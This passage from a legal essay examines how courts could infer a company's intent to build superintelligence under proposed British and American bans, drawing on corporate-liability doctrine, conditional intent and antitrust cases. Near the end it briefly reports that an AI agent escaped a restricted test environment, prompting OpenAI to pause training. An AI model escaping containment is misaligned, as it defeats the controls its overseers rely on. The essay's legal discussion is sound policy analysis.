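| Compute budget | Managers take chips from a profitable chemistry model and give them to the automation team | Every team gets more chips |
| Milestone bonus | Staff earn it when a model designs a better successor without help | Staff earn it when sales double |
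| Evaluation target | Work continues until a model beats the best people on every test | Work continues until a model predicts chemical reactions reliably |

Records like these are usually better evidence than private thoughts, because somebody had to commit money or staff. A manager who moves 10,000 chips to a project, unlike an engineer speculating about superintelligence, has to justify the decision to people who wanted the chips for something else. Records of such decisions also tend to include names, dates and approvals, and a prosecutor can check whether the company carried the decisions out.

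Decisions reveal the most about a company's aim when the permitted aim and the prohibited one conflict. If the example company delayed a drug-discovery tool that was ready to sell so that its automation team could have the chips, "general AI for science" would describe its goal less convincingly. The company could still reply that faster research would produce a better tool later.

The British draft mentions several of these records as evidence of whether someone directed activities in Britain. A court could look at funding decisions, powers to start or stop projects, the allocation of staff and compute, and the setting of technical objectives. Records that show who was in charge would often also indicate what that person wanted.

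Internal documents can mislead, though. A manager may promise superintelligence in a budget request because that is how people at the company get chips. A safety team may set a target for automated research to find out when a model becomes dangerous. In that case the prosecutor needs to know what the company planned to do once a model reached the target, since a plan to stop suggests caution and a bonus for reaching it suggests the opposite.

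The strength of a document as evidence also depends on its author's role in the company. Brockman was a co-founder who took part in the decisions he wrote about, but when he wrote "we" he may have included people who had not agreed. A junior engineer's plan is weaker evidence of the company's aims unless someone with authority adopted it. Whose intentions count as the company's is a separate legal question.

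Plans also change. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, 16 months after Brockman wrote in his journal that he wanted a b-corp. Musk could argue that the company was carrying out that plan, but it had remained a nonprofit in between, and its need for money had grown. A prosecutor relying on an old roadmap would face the same difficulty, because the developer must have had the prohibited aim when it did the work named in the charge. For the example company, a budget approved the week before a training run would be stronger evidence than a memo from five years earlier, even if only the memo used the word "superintelligence".

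## Whose intent counts as the company's

A roadmap or memo can show what its author wanted, but people at a large developer may want different things. To convict the company, a prosecutor must also establish that the author's intent counts as the company's.

Suppose the example company's chief scientist hopes to build superintelligence. The chief executive wants to sell software to laboratories, most of the board wants to take the company public, and the investors want a profit. People in the company may also know different things. An evaluator knows that the newest model can design its own successor but has no say in what the company trains next. The executive who approves the next run sees a schedule and a budget but not the test results.

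ControlAI's draft of the British bill applies to companies as well as individuals, but it has no rule for deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's. A British court would therefore have to use the general law. An American court would probably do the same under S. 5493.

### The American rule: one employee is enough

American federal courts hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court applied it to crime in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates to sugar shippers. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove that at least one employee met every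 element of the offense, including the mental state.

That employee doesn't have to be senior, and may even have disobeyed instructions. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent had joined an illegal boycott of a supplier, although his managers had told him not to. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code instead requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offense.

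A company could try to exploit the federal rule by dividing its staff into units so that no employee knew enough to be guilty. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the doctrine of collective knowledge to a case with that pattern. James McDonough regularly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from a Boston bank by handing one teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but this one failed to report 31 of his.

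In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction for willfully failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up their work and shouldn't escape liability just because no one employee knew every part.

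Under a ban on deploying models that can automate AI research, a prosecutor could combine an evaluator's knowledge of what the model can do with an engineer's knowledge that the company is using it. The company would then count as knowing that it was deploying a banned system, even if the evaluator and the engineer had never met.

The bank's conviction rested on more than pooled knowledge. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew she should report McDonough's withdrawals and once chose not to because he was "a good customer". The First Circuit treated this as evidence of the bank's intent, even though the jury had acquitted Murphy of helping the bank commit the crime. The court added that jurors could have found "flagrant indifference", since employees thought McDonough might be a bookie and didn't ask whether to report him.

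### Why courts rarely pool intent

Most courts that have considered the question refuse to combine what different employees knew into an intent that no employee had. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990), a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge can be aggregated but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly".

In a civil fraud case, the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, refused to pool even what different employees knew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired a contractor, SAIC, to give impartial advice on recycling radioactive material, but SAIC was also working for companies with an interest in the subject. The trial judge let jurors combine everything SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because jurors could have reached it even if no single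 employee knew about both the contract and the conflict of interest.

In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), Massachusetts's highest court held that several people's carelessness can't add up to recklessness by a company. A nursing home resident with dementia had died in 2004 after her wheelchair fell down the front steps. An administrative employee had misunderstood an instruction and deleted the order for her alarm bracelet, and the substitute nurse on duty didn't know she needed one. Prosecutors charged the company that owned the home with manslaughter but charged none of its employees. The court acknowledged one federal ruling the other way, in a 2005 securities case about WorldCom.

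Recent federal prosecutors came closest to pooling employees' intent in the case against Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety. They told a grand jury that it could find a willful violation in the actions of all the company's employees, and the judge let the charges stand. But at trial, according to Nyquist and colleagues, the judge told jurors that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

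A later Massachusetts ruling lets prosecutors pool employees' knowledge when an offense requires only knowledge, but still forbids them to pool recklessness. The distinction makes some sense, because two people can each know half of a fact, whereas recklessness requires someone who saw the risk and went ahead. If federal courts followed Massachusetts, the recklessness standard in S. 5493 might be harder to prove against a company with scattered information than a knowledge standard would be, even though knowledge is more blameworthy. A prosecutor could reply that under the Model Penal Code, proof of knowledge also satisfies a recklessness requirement, but a court might well regard that as a way around the rule against pooling recklessness.

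Keeping evaluators away from executives would still be a risky defense. The D.C. Circuit said that a contractor's structure could help prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness if it prevented the contractor from learning the truth. Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to test these limits for now. In December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual.

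Even without pooling, a prosecutor can prove intent from internal documents, without a confession. In the government's civil racketeering case against the tobacco companies, the D.C. Circuit (2009) looked for intent to defraud in the individuals who made, ordered or approved false statements. But it let the trial judge infer that intent from decades of internal research and memos on the dangers of smoking, even if the executive who denied those dangers had never received a particular memo.

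By the same reasoning, a court could infer that a developer's executives knew their research was leading toward superintelligence if years of internal reports discussed it, though a single memo would not be enough. That would prove only that they knew, not that they aimed to build it. The tobacco executives' knowledge showed an intent to deceive because they told the public the opposite of what they knew.

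### Britain's senior managers

English law used to make it very hard to convict large companies. Prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The best-known example is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop had charged a customer a shilling more for washing powder than its poster promised, because the manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defense if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The Lords held that the manager was "another person", since running one shop did not make him part of the company's directing mind. The MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large company to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers"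 (Hansard 1971). Under this rule, a developer could probably blame its chief scientist too, unless the scientist sat on the board or had full control of research.

Parliament relaxed the directing-mind rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made companies liable for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery by a "senior manager" acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offense from June 29, 2026, so it would cover offenses under a superintelligence ban without further legislation. The directing-mind rule still applies, according to Mondaq, but under the senior-manager rule prosecutors don't have to show that the company authorized or knew about the conduct.

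A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in making decisions about them. Actual influence matters more than job title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A chief scientist who decides what a lab trains would almost certainly qualify. The head of the automation team is a harder case, because a team with 2 percent of the staff doesn't look like a substantial part of the company, but it might if it used half the chips. Courts have not settled such questions, because prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 test by May 2026, according to Slaughter and May.

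The British rule is harsher than the American one in one respect, because it applies even if the manager did not mean to benefit the company. Suppose the chief scientist secretly takes chips from a profitable chemistry model to pursue superintelligence as a private cause. An American company could argue that the scientist betrayed it rather than acted on its behalf. A British company could not use that defense, and having good compliance procedures would not be a defense either. It could only hope that prosecutors decided a trial was not in the public interest.

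Even if nobody senior wanted superintelligence, British prosecutors could charge the company with recklessness under clause 8 of the draft, which takes account of what the accused knew. A prosecutor would argue that a company knows everything in its files, but the draft doesn't specify whether it does.

### Australia's corporate culture

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's intent without finding a guilty manager. Section 12.3 says a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorized or permitted the offense, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a high managerial agent, or by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach or failed to maintain one that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices across the company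 or in the part where the offense took place.

This suits a developer that officially forbids work on superintelligence but promotes the researchers who get closest to it. Under the Code, it is relevant whether the employee who broke the law reasonably expected a senior manager to allow it. A researcher who had watched colleagues earn bonuses for similar work could reasonably expect a senior manager to allow theirs.

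The rule's weakness is that it can treat neglect as intention. A company that never trained its staff on the ban may have failed to maintain a culture of compliance, but it didn't necessarily intend to build superintelligence. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, so there are few decisions on how far courts would take them.

### Can a company intend what nobody in it intends?

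In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use the way groups vote to argue that a group can have attitudes of its own. Suppose three directors agree that the company should build superintelligence if it is possible, affordable and profitable, and they vote on each question separately. Each director votes no on a different question and yes on the other two. All three questions pass by two votes to one, so the company adopts the project, although each director, deciding alone, would have rejected it.

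The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez takes the opposite view in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). He thinks talk of a company's intentions is figurative, because only its members have minds and act on what they intend.

The voting example would matter less in court than in philosophy. Once the directors order their staff to build superintelligence, they legally intend to build it, even if each of them thinks the project is a mistake. A court could then convict the company based on their intent. The dispute matters only when nobody who ordered or did the work intended to build superintelligence. Most American courts then reach the result Velasquez would favor, while a court applying the Australian culture test could reach List and Pettit's.

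### When individuals answer for the company

Clause 22 of the British draft works in the other direction and makes individuals liable for crimes committed by their company or colleagues. It covers anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offense, and anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to it. The law would treat them as having committed the offense themselves. To avoid this, an individual must show all three of the following:

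- that they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offense or contribute to one
- that they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so
- that they took all reasonable steps to make sure they were not

An honest engineer could easily fail the second condition, because almost anyone who works on large general models could reasonably know that the work *might* contribute to an offense. Combined with section 250, the clause could mean that if the chief scientist intends superintelligence, the company is guilty as well, and every engineer who contributed then needs the defense. English courts have sometimes softened rules like this by requiring the accused only to produce some evidence for a defense, which the prosecution must then disprove.

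The clause might also cover an investor who paid for the work, if a court thought the investor partly responsible for it. Otherwise investors' aims count for little, because investors are neither employees nor managers.

American law has a narrower rule for senior executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he intended or personally caused it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

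Park's fines came to $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives under the same doctrine. But the doctrine applies to strict-liability laws, so it doesn't fit the prison sentences in S. 5493. Congress could use it for a lesser offense, such as failing to stop a banned training run. A chief executive might then be fined without proof of intent.

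### Who wrote the memo

Suppose the example company's memo reads: "Automating our research is the way to superintelligence, and that is what we should be building." The author's position would affect the case against the company as follows:

| Rule | A junior researcher wrote it | The chief scientist wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| US: *respondeat superior* | The aim counts if the researcher pursued it at work, partly for the company's benefit | The aim counts on the same terms, and is easier to connect to the company's projects |
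| US: collective knowledge | The company may know what the researcher knew, but doesn't acquire the aim | The same |
| UK: directing mind | The aim doesn't count | The aim counts only if the scientist is on the board or has full control of research |
| UK: senior manager | The aim doesn't count unless a senior manager shared it | The aim almost certainly counts |
| Australia: corporate culture | The memo is some evidence of culture, especially if managers read it and did nothing | The memo is strong evidence, and the scientist may also count as a high managerial agent |

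If the ban covered all work aimed at superintelligence, the American rule could make the company guilty because one junior researcher ran experiments toward it, even if everyone else only wanted a research assistant. Prosecutors might not bring such a case, and under the Model Penal Code they would have to show that someone senior authorized or tolerated the work. The researcher's words alone would not be enough under either rule, since someone who wrote the memo and then spent the year improving a chemistry model would have had the aim but done no work toward it.

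The junior author of a memo that only warned about superintelligence could still be prosecuted under clause 22. Sending the memo to the chief scientist would be a reasonable step, but it would also prove that the author knew the work might be illegal, and that knowledge rules out the defense. ControlAI's draft directs the minister to create immunity for whistleblowers who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", which contains clause 22 but not the main offenses, so a researcher who had kept working on the project couldn't be sure of protection.

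## Intending to build superintelligence only if it is safe

The chief scientist's memo would be harder to use against the example company if it had ended "but only if we can make it safe". Several real developers attach similar conditions to their plans. Lawyers call an intention to act only if some condition holds "conditional intent", and the leading American case on it concerns carjacking.

### Holloway and the hard time

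Francois Holloway and an armed accomplice picked out cars they wanted and followed each one until it parked. The accomplice then drew a gun and threatened to shoot unless the driver handed over the keys. He later testified that they had planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence.

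The federal carjacking law applied only to people who acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that this included an intent to kill or seriously hurt the driver only if necessary. The government had to prove that the defendant had this intent when he took the car, so a bluff would not have been enough. The Court rejected Holloway's argument that the law required an intent to hurt the driver whatever happened.

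The majority relied partly on older cases, including one in which an Illinois union organizer pointed a revolver at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit. It drew from these cases the principle that a defendant cannot escape liability by demanding that the victim meet a condition "the defendant has no right to impose".

Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought this was not what "intent" means in English. Someone might say he intends to go to Louisiana for Christmas even if the trip depends on a bonus he hopes to get. But nobody with a seriously ill friend says he intends to attend the friend's funeral next week. According to Scalia, the word never covers a plan that depends on something the speaker hopes will not happen, and a carjacker like Holloway hopes the driver won't resist.

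A developer that would build superintelligence only if it proved safe is more like the traveler than the carjacker, because it hopes the condition will be met. Scalia made the same distinction when he discussed two drug cases in which the conspirators would complete the deal only if the drugs were good enough. He did not count these as conditional intent in his sense, because the conspirators did not want the drugs to be bad. So even Scalia might have said that the developer intends to build superintelligence, at least if it thinks success is reasonably likely. A lab that privately thought safe superintelligence was very unlikely would have a better argument that it lacked this intent.

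### Conditions that remove the harm

Holloway's condition did not protect the drivers, who lost their cars if they met it. Section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code* makes an exception for conditions that do remove the harm. A conditional purpose still counts as a purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law in question. A burglar who plans to take the jewelry only if the owners are asleep has the purpose of stealing, because sleeping owners lose their jewelry too. Someone who borrows a neighbor's ladder and means to keep it only if the neighbor agrees to sell it does not have that purpose.

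The majority quoted this section in a footnote, but federal criminal law has no general provision like it, as Justice Thomas pointed out in his own dissent. Congress would have to include one in a ban or leave the question to the courts. English courts also accept that intention can be conditional. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of armed bank robbers who hope not to fire their guns but intend to if they meet resistance. No English statute sets out a general exception like the Code's.

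Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about whether conditional intent is a special category. *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* (Yaffe 2004) starts from the fact that an intention can change what kind of act someone has committed. Telling an untruth is a lie only if the speaker has a certain intention, and assault with intent to kill is a much more serious crime than assault. We can then ask what the intention adds to the act, and whether a conditional intention adds the same thing. Holloway's accomplice was more dangerous than a man bluffing with the same gun, even though every driver gave up the keys. A developer's training run is likewise more dangerous if it is part of a plan to build superintelligence. A developer with a safety condition still has such a plan but intends to abandon it if superintelligence isn't safe, so the condition's effect on the danger depends on how likely the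 developer is to abandon the plan.

Child argues in *Understanding ulterior mens rea* that conditional intentions are not a special category, because every intention about future conduct is conditional. One robber intends to rob a shop only if she can't pay her rent. Another has no such condition in mind but would give up if she found police around the shop. Child thinks courts have gone wrong by treating only the first kind of intention as a problem. If Child is right, "only if it is safe" doesn't set a developer's plan apart from ordinary plans, which all depend on conditions such as the money lasting. A court would ask only whether the company had decided to go ahead if the condition held. This test is simpler than Scalia's, but the fact that all such intentions are conditional doesn't explain why the neighbor's consent matters in the ladder case. To explain that, a court needs to know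 what the law is meant to prevent.

### The conditions developers have set

Safe Superintelligence Inc. makes safety part of its only product, but that isn't quite a commitment to build superintelligence only if it is safe. On its launch page in 2024, the company said that it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it didn't say what it would do if safety fell behind. Stopping would be unusually hard for the company because it has nothing else to sell.

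The large labs have been more explicit. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying that it would "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond their ability to operate them safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in similar circumstances. But when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it no longer committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors were doing.

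On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further than any of these promises, writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards requirement has any force, but limits that can loosen still allow a lab to build superintelligence once it meets the conditions.

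### The harm a ban targets

Whether these conditions would help a developer in court depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. A sincere promise to build only a controllable superintelligence probably negates the harm if the ban is meant to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. But if the ban is meant to stop companies from building superintelligence without public permission, a company's own view of safety is irrelevant.

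The American sponsors have described both harms. In the September press release, Sanders spoke of banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control". That wording would favor a developer who intended to build superintelligence only if it was safe. But he also said that the people of the world, not a few technology owners, must determine the future. The bill's definition of superintelligence makes no exception for systems that their makers can control, so a court would probably treat building one at all as the harm. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also combines the two. It calls for scientific consensus and public support, and a developer's private conclusion that its system was safe would supply neither.

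This is how four possible conditions would fare under the Code's rule:

| The developer will build superintelligence only if | The ban targets uncontrollable superintelligence | The ban targets building it without public permission |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests show that people can control the system | The condition negates the harm, if the developer means it | It doesn't |
| Independent auditors agree that people can control it | The same, and the promise is easier to believe | It doesn't, unless the law lets the auditors give permission |
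| The legislature lifts the ban | The planned act would be legal | The planned act would be legal |
| A rival is about to build one first | It doesn't | It doesn't |

"Safe" can also mean two things under ControlAI's draft of the British bill, which defines superintelligence by its capacity to overcome bodies such as the army or the police. A developer might mean that its system couldn't do this, in which case the system wouldn't be a superintelligence under clause 3 and the developer wouldn't need to argue that its intent was conditional. Or the developer might mean that the system could do this but never would, because it had been trained well or kept under control. That system would still be a superintelligence, since the clause covers anything that "can" do this. Most talk of safe superintelligence seems closer to the second meaning.

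The draft's statement of purpose doesn't help such a developer either. According to clause 1, the aim is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, with no distinction between safe and unsafe kinds.

Under clause 7(3)(b), a developer charged with the intentional offense cannot defend itself by showing that it worked under "codes of practice, self-regulatory commitments, or other arrangements" meant to limit the risk, unless an enactment required them. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but a British court would probably read "enactment" as British legislation. The developer could still deny that it ever intended to build superintelligence, but given clause 1, a court would have little reason to accept a promise to build only safe superintelligence as evidence that it did not. A safety framework that slowed the work might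 reduce the sentence.

### The last step and the work before it

A condition usually applies to one step, while a developer may commit the offense several steps earlier. Holloway's condition covered the shooting but not the taking of the car. The example company might likewise sincerely intend to stop before the final training run if its safety tests fail, while a team is already automating AI research with no such condition.

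Under ControlAI's draft, that work is enough for a charge under clause 7 or clause 14. The company intends to do this research unconditionally, so its promise about the final run is not a defense to either charge. It would have a better argument if it had made the research itself conditional, for example by refusing to start automating research until outside experts approved its controls.

Altman and Brockman's post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, has the same two parts. They are willing to end up never building superintelligence, but they write that for now it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If a ban covered only superintelligence itself, a defense lawyer could read the two statements together as a plan to stop short of it. If the ban also covered precursors, the second statement could describe the offense.

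Conditional intent can also catch developers who have no present plan to build superintelligence. Scalia imagined a man who buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife that he could always resell it if they badly needed money. If conditional intent is enough, he possesses the drug with intent to distribute it, even if he then uses it all himself. Suppose the example company's chief executive tells an investor that the automation team could turn to superintelligence if a rival came close. That condition doesn't negate the harm under any ban, so on a literal reading of the Code the company might already have the prohibited purpose while it is making a research assistant. A court could reasonably resist this result, because someone can mention an option without having decided to use it.

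### Who decides that it is safe

In practice, a developer who intends to build superintelligence only if it is safe has to rely on its own judgment that the system is safe, and that judgment may be wrong. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of the systems a lab could build would be safe, and its tests pass 90 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of every 100 systems it considered, the lab would build 27 safe ones and 14 unsafe ones, so about a third of the systems it built would be unsafe.

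A lab that made an honest mistake of this kind wouldn't have the purpose of building an unsafe system. But it might well be reckless if it knew how often its tests failed. A legislature that wants to prevent the mistake, not just punish bad motives, has a reason to take the decision away from the developer.

OpenAI has accepted part of this. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that in September 2026 Altman supported independent auditors but said that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation. The November proposal says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is close to a condition of public consent, but it is not a promise to wait for society's decision. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. A jury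 would therefore have to establish what the limit was before deciding whether OpenAI meant to stop there.

### Testing whether the developer meant it

If a ban targets superintelligence of any kind, a judge can reject the safety condition as a matter of law, without hearing evidence about it. If the ban targets only the unsafe kind, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer would have built it even if it were unsafe. Scalia warned that it is "infinitely more difficult" to establish what someone would have done in a situation that he hoped to avoid and perhaps never thought about. Holloway's accomplice had told the court what he would have done, but a developer's staff might disagree about what the developer would have done.

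The best substitute for such testimony is probably a stopping rule that the company wrote before it knew the test results. The rule is good evidence of a real condition if it specifies which score on which test ends the project and gives the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the next model. "We will stop if the risks become unacceptable" is weak evidence, because the managers can decide later what they find acceptable. It also matters who can change the rule. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A prosecutor would argue that the company's true condition was that the system be safe or that a rival go first.

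Past behavior is harder to fake. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". If the company's records confirm that the pause hurt its competitive position, the pause is serious evidence that safety concerns can stop its work. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up superintelligence for good, because that would be a far greater sacrifice than a temporary halt.

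A prosecutor might contrast the November statement with one from three years earlier. *Governance of superintelligence*, written by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in 2023, says it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, and concludes that "we have to get it right". This suggests that Altman and Brockman thought at the time that never building it was unrealistic. But they were writing about stopping the whole world, not one company, and they may have changed their minds since.

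The company's budget may be better evidence of its intent than either statement. A company that takes its safety condition seriously has to plan for the possibility that the condition won't be met. Suppose the example company had borrowed $20 billion for chips and could repay it only by selling a superintelligent system. Its lawyers could point to a careful safety policy, but its finance director would have to explain how the company could follow that policy and survive. If the same chips could earn their cost by running the chemistry model, the company could afford to stop, and a jury would have more reason to believe that it meant what it wrote.

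## Monopolization cases: inferring aim from emails and conduct

American courts have long read company emails and budgets for signs of a forbidden aim, mostly in monopolization cases. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, makes it illegal to monopolize or attempt to monopolize any part of trade. A company may still become a monopoly by making a better product or running its business better, but it may not gain or keep that position by shutting out rivals in other ways, for example with contracts that forbid shops to stock competing goods.

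A company that halves its prices may be passing on lower costs, or it may be trying to bankrupt its rivals so that it can charge more later. Its rivals lose customers in both cases, so a court can't infer the company's aim from that effect alone. A court enforcing a superintelligence ban would have the same trouble inferring the aim of a team that automates AI research.

### What an attempt requires

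Shirley and Larry McQuillan distributed products made of sorbothane, a shock-absorbing plastic. The manufacturer wanted them to give up their athletic-shoe business. The son of the man who ran the manufacturer co-owned another distributor, Spectrum Sports. He told Shirley McQuillan that she would be "looking for work" if she didn't come to terms with him. The McQuillans refused, the manufacturer stopped supplying them, and their business failed. A jury awarded them about $1.7 million, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law.

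The trial judge had let jurors infer from unfair conduct alone that the defendants were trying to gain a monopoly and were dangerously close to getting one. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), Justice White, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this. To prove attempted monopolization, a plaintiff must show three things:

- predatory or anticompetitive conduct
- a specific intent to monopolize
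- a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power

Specific intent is an aim beyond the act itself, in this case to destroy competition or build a monopoly. Wanting more sales is not enough. Unfair tactics may help to prove the aim, but they don't show how close the company is to a monopoly. A court has to define the market and examine the company's power in it to determine that.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill is closer to the instruction the Supreme Court rejected. It counts a plan to improve a precursor skill as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, so one document can prove both the conduct and the aim, and nobody has to prove that superintelligence is near. Parliament could make that choice, since White was only interpreting an American statute.

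The elements of an attempt go back to *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905). According to *Attempt to Monopolize and Conspiracy to Monopolize*, the defendants made up about 60 percent of the country's livestock buyers and fresh meat sellers. They argued that several of their acts were legal. Justice Holmes answered that "the plan may make the parts unlawful", a line Jonathan Kanter (2026), a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, quotes in *Antitrust for the AI Era*.

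Holmes also explained why an attempt depends on intent. If what a company has done so far can't produce a monopoly without further steps, the danger comes from its intention to take those steps. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Buying chips, hiring researchers and training this year's model won't produce superintelligence without further work, so the danger depends on whether the developer intends to continue.

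### Why a finished monopoly needs less proof of intent

The law requires less proof of intent once a company has a monopoly. Alcoa made more than 90 percent of the new aluminum ingot sold in the United States, and it kept adding capacity before newcomers could enter the market. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand refused to require specific intent, because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". *Antitrust Intent* calls this a famous attempt to eliminate the inquiry into intent from monopolization law. General intent is enough, meaning that the company deliberately did the things that gained or kept its monopoly.

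The difference makes sense because a court can examine the harm an existing monopoly does. In an attempt case, the harm is still in the future, so proof of the defendant's aim has to make up for part of the missing evidence. A superintelligence ban would deal almost entirely with attempts, so courts could seldom use Hand's shortcut.

Lawyers still argue about the role of intent. In a June 2026 brief in a case against Johnson & Johnson, the American Antitrust Institute (2026) urged a federal appeals court not to add an intent requirement to civil monopolization, partly because companies can manufacture or suppress evidence of intent. It accepts that attempted monopolization does require specific intent.

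The institute was supporting the plaintiff, and its position illustrates two separate roles of intent. Requiring proof of intent makes the plaintiff's case harder, while admitting evidence of intent usually helps the plaintiff because jurors see the embarrassing emails. The example company would therefore welcome a ban that required purpose, but would want to keep its memo from the jury.

### The case against aggressive emails

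Rose Acre Farms, an Indiana egg producer, grew from 1.5 million hens in 1977 to 3.4 million in 1982, partly by offering supermarkets very low prices. Seven rivals sued, alleging that it was selling below cost to drive them out. Their best evidence of intent was a remark by Rose Acre's president, David Rust, who had told a competitor during a visit, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." The company's treasurer had also answered "No" when asked if production costs had anything to do with its prices. A jury awarded $9.3 million before tripling, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

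The appeals court agreed with the judge. In *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that competitors naturally want to take each other's customers and enjoy doing it, and that a jury that punishes them for saying so will punish competition. Searching company files for nasty quotations also makes lawsuits longer and, he thought, less accurate.

He especially criticized the rivals for treating the treasurer's answer as conclusive evidence. In a competitive market, a seller has to accept the going price whatever its costs are. A predator would watch its costs closely, because it needs to know how large a loss it can bear. So the answer suggested that Rose Acre was an ordinary competitor, and the jury had probably misunderstood it. Jurors could easily make the same mistake about a technical remark in an AI researcher's email.

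Easterbrook preferred to ask first whether Rose Acre, which produced about 1 percent of the nation's eggs, could ever raise its prices enough to recover its losses. If it couldn't, customers got cheap eggs, and "even the most vicious intent" was harmless.

He concluded that in predatory pricing cases intent is not a basis for liability or a ground for inferring one. *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993) agrees with him that an intent to harm rivals looks just like an intent to compete, but objects that his holding went further. *Attempts to Monopolize* would also remove the specific intent requirement from attempt cases, but would still admit state-of-mind evidence on particular disputed issues, such as whether a business justification is genuine. A treatise quoted in a Department of Justice report would keep the requirement but let "objective intent" satisfy it, meaning intent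 shown by the use of prohibited means.

Easterbrook's main argument is weaker for superintelligence. Every honest egg seller wants its rivals' business, so Rust's threat did little to distinguish predators from competitors. Under a ban, wanting superintelligence would itself be the forbidden aim, and many software companies don't want it. The argument still applies to vaguer boasts, since a lab whose chief executive promises to "crush" the competition with the smartest model in the world may only want customers.

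### Intent as a guide to effects

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) gives intent a modest role. Microsoft feared that Netscape's web browser would become a platform for programs that could run without Windows, and it used contracts and product design to keep the browser off personal computers. The D.C. Circuit set out a four-step test, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) summarized in a case against Meta. The conduct must harm the competitive process, and the plaintiff must prove that it did. The company may then offer a justification that benefits competition. If the plaintiff can't rebut the justification, it must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

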